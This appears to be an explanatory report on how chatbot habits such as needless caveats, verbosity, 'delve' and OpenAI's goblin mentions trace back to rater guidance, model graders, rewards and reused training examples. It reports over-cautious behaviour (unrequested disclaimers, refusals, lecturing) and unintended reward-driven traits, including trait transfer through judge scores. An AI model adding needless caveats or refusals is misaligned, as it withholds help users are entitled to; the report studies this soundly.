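Whether a chatbot should describe itself as a language model also depends on what the user says. If a user calls the chatbot their favorite AI, a reply that starts "As a large language model" violates the guidance because it deflects the compliment. If the user asks whether it is conscious, the compliant reply includes "I'm a large language model". A rater or program that penalised every mention of being a large language model would misapply the guidance.

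The sentence against hedging is also one of the easiest to override. OpenAI classed it as a "guideline", which the model may set aside if the context suggests that a user or a company building on the model wants something else. A legal-advice service could ask for a disclaimer in every answer, and the model could comply without breaking the Spec. Users who complained about those disclaimers would be objecting to the service's instructions.

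Some later changes encouraged longer answers or more talk of limits. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a September 2025 revision that replaced short refusals with "safe completion", in which the model briefly explains what it can't do and then offers what help it can. A study that only counted words would record this as growing verbosity. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. Under these principles, when a teenager seems at risk, the model should make clear that AI can't replace real-world care. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

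OpenAI then rewrote the Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes the company's notices, the new version is organised around five values, including honesty and care, and "retires most detailed style guidance". The notice doesn't list the retired passages, but a sentence about phrases like "as a large language model" is the sort of detail OpenAI was removing.

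### From raters to model graders

Even in 2024, OpenAI planned to do more with the Spec than give it to raters, and the first draft mentions work on techniques that would let models learn from it directly. By March 2026, the Spec's main purpose had changed. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI writes it mainly to help people, including its own staff, users and policymakers, understand and debate what the models should do. The Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wants but doesn't specify how to produce it.

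The company mentions deliberative alignment, a method it introduced in December 2024 to teach models its safety policies. A model first answers requests with the relevant policy in front of it, reasoning about how the policy applies. Another model, the grader, uses the policy to score the results. OpenAI keeps the good examples, deletes the policy text from the prompts, and trains the model on what remains, so that it learns to apply the policy without seeing it. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the grader again uses the policy to score answers, and the scores serve as a reward. Raters don't have to write or compare any of these answers.

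OpenAI's rule-based rewards for refusals also used a model grader, but they broke the policy into short true-or-false statements. Deliberative alignment gives both the chatbot and the grader the policy's own wording. The wording therefore influences the chatbot more directly than it did when a rater read it, remembered some of it and chose between two answers.

However, OpenAI designed this method for safety and may not use it for style. OpenAI says that behaviours such as safety boundaries, personality and the expression of uncertainty often need different training techniques. So a current model could have learned from a grader when to refuse and from human comparisons how much to hedge, or the reverse.

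Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in addressing its guidance to the model, writing the constitution it published in January 2026 primarily for Claude to read. It also has Claude use the constitution to produce training examples and rank possible answers. The constitution lists needless caveats and unrequested lecturing among the familiar failures of an over-cautious assistant. OpenAI's 2025 rule is similar, but its stated reasons are efficiency and avoiding condescension. Anthropic treats a needless caveat as a failure to help, which it considers a real loss even when the answer does no harm. Both companies still want the model to convey how confident it is, so a model trained under either document would have to work out which of its qualifications are useful.

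These methods change what a researcher would have to show to attribute a habit to an instruction. The second of the four links, that ratings followed the instruction, becomes a question about the grader, which is much easier to test than people are. A developer could have the grader score the same thousand answers with and without the sentence against hedging, then compare the scores.

A grader can also have its own preferences. The AI judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, for instance, often disagreed with people about length. If a grader learned some of its preferences from earlier human comparisons, the preferences of raters from 2022 could still affect a chatbot trained in 2026, even if no rater saw that chatbot's answers.

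### GPT-5.3 Instant

On 3 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, a ChatGPT model for quick everyday answers, and said it reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". The release is the closest thing to a before-and-after case for the Spec's rule against hedging.

In its release note, OpenAI presented the changes as a response to user feedback. It didn't explain why the previous model had added needless caveats or say what training changes were meant to remove them, and it reported no measurement of style. OpenAI reasonably pointed out that problems of tone don't always show up in benchmarks, but caveats are easier to measure than tone. By a standard calculation, about 900 answers from each model would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 15% in the share of answers with a needless caveat.

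The reference to "overly declarative phrasing" suggests that OpenAI thought the model's predecessor stated some things too flatly and qualified others too much. The new model therefore seems not to have simply become more confident, and a count of caveats would measure only part of the change.

OpenAI was also changing the predecessor, GPT-5.2 Instant. On 22 January it made the model's default personality more conversational by editing the system prompt, which requires no new ratings or retraining. On 10 February it updated the model again to make its tone more measured and put the most important information first. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling this update "Not a huge change".

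A comparison between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Instant therefore depends on which week's version of GPT-5.2 one uses. Developers reached the February version under the name "gpt-5.2-chat-latest", so anyone who hadn't saved the earlier version's answers probably couldn't get them later by calling the same name.

OpenAI also had to correct GPT-5.3 Instant on 16 March, less than two weeks after its release, to reduce teaser-like phrases such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". OpenAI did not explain where these phrases came from. They may have been left over from earlier models, or the training that removed caveats may have encouraged them. Lamparth and colleagues found a similar side effect when they penalised length, which made their model sound more certain.

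Finally, GPT-5.3 Instant was supposed to be more accurate, and a more accurate model needs to hedge less often. Suppose a model hedges whenever its chance of being right is below 83%, the threshold in the second calculation above. If better web search reduces the share of questions below that threshold from 30% to 20%, the model will hedge a third less often under the same rule.

### Do the habits persist in late 2026?

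OpenAI's later updates suggest that its models were still wordy after GPT-5.3 Instant. In May 2026, it revised GPT-5.5 Instant to give fewer "overly long or bullet-heavy responses". In October, according to Releasebot, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to be more concise and less flattering for users of the free version or the cheaper Go plan.

These notices are evidence that OpenAI thought the earlier answers were too long, at least for some users. They don't give the average length of an answer before or after the change. Shorter answers also cost less to generate, so OpenAI could have had a financial reason, though it didn't mention one, to shorten them for people who pay little or nothing.

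There is less evidence about hedging. Neither the May nor the October notice mentions caveats. The disclaimers in the back-pain answers described earlier came from models older than those people were using in late 2026, and a disclaimer on a medical question isn't necessarily needless. None of OpenAI's 2026 style updates mentions reminders that the chatbot is an AI, perhaps because these reminders had become rare or because the company had more pressing complaints.

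OpenAI has released Model Spec Evals, a set of tests that check models against as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible. Newer models complied better than older ones. OpenAI thinks most of this improvement is real, although a small part comes from judging old models by new policies. The tests use only a few examples for each statement, so they can show whether a model follows a rule in the chosen scenarios, but not how often an ordinary user encounters a needless hedge.

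Users' complaints don't measure how often a chatbot hedges or pads its answers. If a chatbot adds a pointless caveat to 5% of its answers, someone who sends it twenty messages a day will see about one a day, and may well feel that it never stops. The same complaint could come from a user whose chatbot does it half the time. ChatGPT also lets people choose a base style and adjust traits such as warmth, so two people who complain about the same model may be using different settings. Complaints are useful for finding out what irritates people, but they can't show whether a habit has become more or less common since 2022.

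### When behaviour changes after guidance

The Model Spec's sentence against hedging predates GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI published it in February 2025 and repeated it unchanged that October. The company's release notes list no revision of the Spec between December 2025 and August 2026. If caveats fell in March 2026, something other than the published wording must have changed, whether the comparisons, the grader, the system prompt or OpenAI's internal guidance.

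The rule may still have contributed. Staff could have cited it when deciding which complaints to act on, or added it to a grader's instructions a year late. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind the Spec or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and that a model may generalise in unintended ways. Any of these could explain a delay. The delay shows that publishing the rule was not enough by itself to satisfy OpenAI or its users.

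A rule added to the Spec just before a model's behaviour changes may not have caused the change. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of what its models currently do, and says that much of the writing is translating existing work into simpler language. Researchers might already be training a model to hedge less when a colleague adds that goal to the Spec. Users' complaints could also prompt both the rule and the training. In either case, the rule would appear before the new behaviour, but the model would have changed without it.

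OpenAI may likewise remove a rule because its models no longer need it. The Spec once advised models to show their working before giving the answer to a difficult calculation. OpenAI says its current models learn to do this through reinforcement learning without that advice.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance and announced that GPT-6 would give more concise answers in ChatGPT. It is far more likely that OpenAI had prepared the shorter answers some time before than that removing advice about length caused them.

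If a new release from the same model family gives far fewer caveats and is otherwise about as good, then neither pretraining nor the use of RLHF made the old rate unavoidable. This comparison provides little evidence about what originally caused the caveats, however.

The October update allows an unusually good comparison because OpenAI left the main GPT-6 model on its Plus and Pro plans unchanged. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the average answer fell from 300 words to 220 on the free plan, and from 310 to 300 on the paid plans over the same weeks because people were asking different questions. The update would then account for a drop of about 70 words. A researcher could make the estimate more reliable by sending both models the same questions before and after the update.

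That would measure the effect of the whole update, which also reduced flattery and may have included other changes. To isolate one sentence of guidance, OpenAI would still need the paired training runs described earlier, with the sentence in the grader's instructions for only one run. With a model as the grader, OpenAI could rescore the answers automatically instead of paying for new comparisons, so the main cost would be the second training run.

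## Tracing a verbal habit: OpenAI's goblins, "delve" and a mistaken attribution

OpenAI has explained only briefly why its models hedged or padded their answers. In April 2026 it published a much fuller account of another habit, their tendency to mention goblins. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) uses training records that outsiders never see to trace the habit from the first complaints to a particular reward.

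### From complaints to a reward

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to add both words to the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming, and the rise alone was little evidence of what had caused it.

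A better clue came with GPT-5.4, which mentioned the creatures even more. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, called Nerdy, had a system prompt that told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. OpenAI reasoned that a trend from the internet would have spread more evenly.

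This still didn't show that training was responsible. The prompt encourages whimsy, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask more questions about fantasy games. So OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers the model had written during reinforcement learning, comparing those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

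Comparing answers to the same task rules out differences in what users ask. Reinforcement learning also relies on these comparisons, as Lamparth and colleagues pointed out about length. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of datasets, which OpenAI does not state. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 of them favoring creatures. If each dataset were equally likely to lean either way, at least 16 would favor creatures just over 1% of the time. If OpenAI already suspected this reward, as it says it did, that is good evidence that the reward favored creatures. The evidence would be much weaker if the company had searched through dozens of rewards for an unusual one. The percentage also doesn't measure how much higher the creature answers scored.

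### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

A third of the goblin mentions came from responses without the Nerdy personality, although OpenAI had applied the reward only when that personality was in use. To find out why, the company tracked mentions during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. To use invented figures, if mentions went from 10 to 40 per thousand Nerdy answers, they might go from 0.1 to 0.4 per thousand other answers. The second increase is much smaller in absolute terms, but those other answers make up the great majority of ChatGPT's responses.

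OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's other behaviour. This is plausible because the same model writes the answers in both cases. However, mentions would also have risen together if another part of the training had favoured mentioning creatures in all answers.

OpenAI also described a feedback loop. The reward favors playful answers, some of which happen to contain a goblin, so the model writes more of them. The company then reuses some of the model's answers as examples for it to imitate, which makes goblins more likely still. When OpenAI searched the examples it had used for GPT-5.5, it found many goblins and gremlins, and further investigation turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as well. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

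The loop works much like copying between chatbots, except that OpenAI was copying from itself. It also makes a habit's origin easy to mistake. Someone who saw only GPT-5.5's training examples could reasonably have blamed them for the goblins, without learning that a reward had put many of the goblins in those examples.

### The fix and the recurrence

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin and gremlin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. The drop is only weak evidence that the reward favoring creatures caused the habit, because retiring a personality that produced two-thirds of the goblin mentions would reduce the total whether they came from its training or just from its prompt. For future training, OpenAI removed that reward and filtered out data containing creature words.

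That was too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. The recurrence is better evidence than the drop, because no Nerdy prompt encouraged it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* quotes a user who found that the model "can't stop speaking of bugs as 'gremlins' and 'goblins'", meaning software bugs.

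As a stopgap, OpenAI added a rule to the system prompt in Codex. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), the rule barred the model from talking about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless this was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Users found the rule and began discussing it before OpenAI published its explanation, but they could not tell from the rule why the model had been mentioning goblins.

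OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the rule. Anyone could use it to compare how often Codex mentions goblins with and without the rule, but this would measure only how well the rule suppresses those mentions.

### What OpenAI did not test

OpenAI reports no training run in which it removed only the Nerdy reward. Its fix changed the reward and the training data at the same time, so even if the next model never mentioned goblins, we couldn't tell how much each change had contributed.

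*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more controlled test. Its researchers trained models on the scores of AI judges and found that a judge's trait could pass to the model through the scores. To find out which part of the score was responsible, they had two judges score every answer. They called the average of the two scores c and half the difference between them s, and trained the model on

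reward = c + α × s.

If the judges give an answer 5.2 and 4.8, for example, its reward is 5.0 + 0.2α. With α = 1 this is the first judge's score, and with α = 0 it is the average of the two scores. In both settings where the researchers tried α = 0, it stopped the transfer, although the model still learned the format of the task. The part of the reward that carried the trait made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance.

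OpenAI could try something similar by replacing the goblin in each goblin answer with a plainer metaphor, scoring the answer again, and subtracting the difference between the two scores from the original reward. This would leave the rest of the Nerdy reward intact. If a model trained on the adjusted reward stopped talking about goblins both with and without the Nerdy prompt, that would be very strong evidence that the original reward caused the habit.

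Even then, a rater instruction would not necessarily be the cause. OpenAI doesn't say whether people or a model supplied the Nerdy scores, or what guidance they had. Perhaps a grader was told to reward playful language and treated a goblin as an easy sign of it. That would resemble the suspected effect of the humility instruction on InstructGPT's raters, but this is a guess. The investigation provides direct evidence for only one of the four links from instruction to habit, the one about the reward.

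The exact wording of such guidance might matter too. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* reports one case in which a transfer effect appeared with one wording of the judge's preference but not with two others. So a general description of what OpenAI told its grader might not be enough to explain the goblins.

### "Delve" before and after preference training

Outsiders can't search a company's rewards, so they often have to infer a habit's cause from the finished model. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), for instance, examines chatbots' frequent use of emphatic corrections of the form "not X, but Y". It describes RLHF as probably the decisive cause, alongside web text such as advertising copy, but acknowledges that this is an inference. It compares chatbots with people, not with the same models before preference training.

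Tom Juzek and Zina Ward of Florida State University made that comparison for individual words in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024). They began with 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of mostly biomedical research, and looked for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason, which excluded "omicron". They then kept only the words that ChatGPT-3.5 also used more than people did when it wrote abstracts of the same papers. This left 21 words, including "delves", which had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words.

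The words were much rarer in earlier scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so the model was probably not just reproducing the frequencies of its training text. Juzek and Ward checked a popular theory that "delve" came from raters who spoke Nigerian English or a similar variety, and found no support for it in samples of English from different countries. But the samples for most varieties contained only about a million words each. "Delve" appeared 0.58 times per million words in the 2020 abstracts, and at that rate a sample would usually contain one instance or none, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

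To see whether later training might be responsible, they gave abstracts by people and by ChatGPT to two versions of Llama 2 and measured how surprising the text was to each version, with higher scores meaning more surprising. With the base version, ChatGPT's abstracts scored slightly higher than people's (1.633 against 1.616). With the chat version, which had further training including RLHF, they scored much lower (0.886 against 1.051). This fits the idea that later training made ChatGPT's style more predictable to Llama, but it can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the other training, or "delve" from the rest of that style.

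In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts to the base and instruct versions of a small Llama 3.2 model, had each write the rest, and counted the words. The instruct version was trained on comparisons through direct preference optimisation. The table shows how often some words appeared per million words.

| Word | Base version | Instruct version | Increase |
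|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,343% |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2,591% |

The base version used "nuanced" only about once in 2.3 million words, so the exact percentage means little, though the instruct version used the word more than a hundred times. "Radar" is probably an accident of the sample, because a few of the abstracts were about radar and only the instruct version kept to the subject. The overall pattern is still hard to dismiss, because of the 814 words that the instruct version used significantly more than the base version, 813 were also more common in its text than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

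This is good evidence that training after the base model changed Llama's vocabulary. The evidence that human preferences caused the change is weaker, since the instruct version had also received instruction tuning and safety training. Juzek and Ward set these aside because neither was known to cause overused words. But OpenAI's goblins suggest that a model can learn to overuse a word from example answers as well as from a reward.

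### Do people prefer these words?

Juzek and Ward tested this twice. In the 2024 study, 201 people in India chose between two abstracts that ChatGPT had written about the same paper, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none. Participants had no significant preference overall, but when the first sentence contained "delve", they chose the version without the 21 words about 58% of the time.

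This could mean that "delve" was already notorious. People who had heard that it was a sign of ChatGPT may have marked it down, which raters in 2022 would have had no reason to do. The pairs were also imperfect, because ChatGPT sometimes had to insert a word such as "surpasses" where it didn't fit the meaning, which made the abstract worse whether or not readers liked the word.

For the 2025 study, they had Llama write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts instead of forcing words in. They scored each version by how much more often its words appeared in the instruct model's writing than in the base model's, then paired high-scoring and low-scoring versions of similar length. The 400 participants came from countries such as Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. They excluded about 47% of participants for failing attention checks, answering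 too quickly or completing too few items, which left 4,039 ratings. The remaining participants chose the high-scoring version 52.4% of the time.

Juzek and Ward describe this preference as highly significant, but their main test treats every rating as independent, although each person gave about 19. A second analysis, a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs, gave the same estimate, but they tested it against zero instead of 50%, which would mean no preference. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is about 1.5 standard errors above an even split. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

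If the preference is real, it could still be strong enough to explain the increase in word use. "Underscore" became 29 times as common in Llama, and in the idealised formula from the start of this report, a 52.4% preference multiplies the odds of a trait 29-fold when β is just under 0.03. The match is only suggestive, because participants were choosing between whole abstracts with several of these words, not between "underscore" and "show".

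"Nuanced" fits less well. It had the largest increase of any word, yet participants chose the high-scoring abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", and 54.5% of the time when it didn't. Perhaps they had learned to recognise this word too. The study can't show whether people like "delve", because the researchers had removed every abstract that contained it or other well-known AI words.

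Juzek and Ward instructed participants only to choose the abstract they preferred overall, so any preference came from the participants' own taste or from the rating task. They suggest that both contributed. Raters tend to be young, and most of the overused words were already becoming more popular before chatbots. Raters in a hurry may also treat a scholarly-sounding word as a sign of quality. The study had no older, unhurried or Global North group for comparison, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

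### The model that OpenAI had not trained with RLHF

For much of 2022, many people who studied OpenAI's models believed that RLHF caused text-davinci-002's odd behavior. One of them, a researcher who writes as Janus, published a post that originally had "due to RLHF" in its title. The post, now called *Mysteries of mode collapse*, describes how the model kept giving nearly the same answer when many answers would have been reasonable.

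Its first example is a hedged answer to Janus's question "Are bugs real?" The model almost always responded that there was no one answer, and it often gave the next token a probability above 99%. When Janus rewrote parts of the answer and let the model continue, it usually returned to the conclusion that people must decide for themselves whether bugs are real. The older base model davinci gave much more varied answers.

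Janus first thought the model might have learned a stock response to controversial questions and applied it too widely. That would have made a rater instruction a likely cause. But the model was also repetitive on uncontroversial prompts. When Janus asked for a random number from 0 to 100, it strongly favored 97. RLHF seemed a good explanation for both behaviors, since reinforcement learning often makes a model's output less varied.

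But OpenAI had not used RLHF to train text-davinci-002. Janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, on 19 November 2022 after hearing this from several credible sources.

The mistake was understandable, because OpenAI's InstructGPT paper described RLHF and people assumed that the InstructGPT models they were using were the ones in the paper. In a sidenote to its announcement of those models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI said that customers were getting versions made with "a similar but slightly different training method", which it promised to describe later. Few people seem to have noticed the sidenote.

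Janus discussed the model's behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and none of them objected to the words "due to RLHF". Janus took the silence of people who might have known better as confirmation, and later apologised for contributing to a "misinformation cascade". The correction only partly worked. Janus changed the original post's title and added a note at the top, but left RLHF in the text and asked readers to substitute "mystery method". In March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* said that the connection had "stuck" and that several later posts had assumed it.

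### What the correction did and did not rule out

OpenAI eventually published an index of its models and how it trained them. It trained text-davinci-002 on human-written demonstrations and on model answers that raters had scored 7 out of 7. It used RLHF only for text-davinci-003. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* also explains this distinction.

So raters had influenced text-davinci-002 after all. Training a model on only top-rated answers can make a habit more common without any reinforcement learning. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of a model's answers are hedged, and raters give 7 out of 7 to 12% of the hedged answers and 8% of the plain ones. If the developer keeps only the answers rated 7, 27% of them are hedged. If the developer trains a new model on those answers and repeats the process twice more, the share reaches 46%. An instruction to reward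 humility could have caused the answer about bugs in this way, even though blaming RLHF was wrong.

RLHF might also have contributed indirectly. When someone asked which models had written the top-rated answers, Jan Leike of OpenAI replied that they came from "a mix of previously trained models". If some of those models had learned the habit through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked it up by imitating them.

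The 2023 post tested text-davinci-003 on the same request for a random number and found no strong preference for 97. It also noted that ordinary training on examples usually lacks RLHF's penalty for drifting from the starting model. But the results varied with the prompt, and the post presented its conclusion as uncertain. In the comments, one experienced user argued that text-davinci-003 was much more rigid than text-davinci-002 at writing poetry, and that measuring variety one token at a time could miss this. For example, a model can use different words in every poem and still give them all the same cheerful ending.

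OpenAI could have prevented the original mistake by publishing the index when it released the models. The index only needed to match each model's name with its training method. Working out whether RLHF was indirectly responsible would require a more detailed record, showing which model wrote each top-rated answer and how OpenAI had trained that model.
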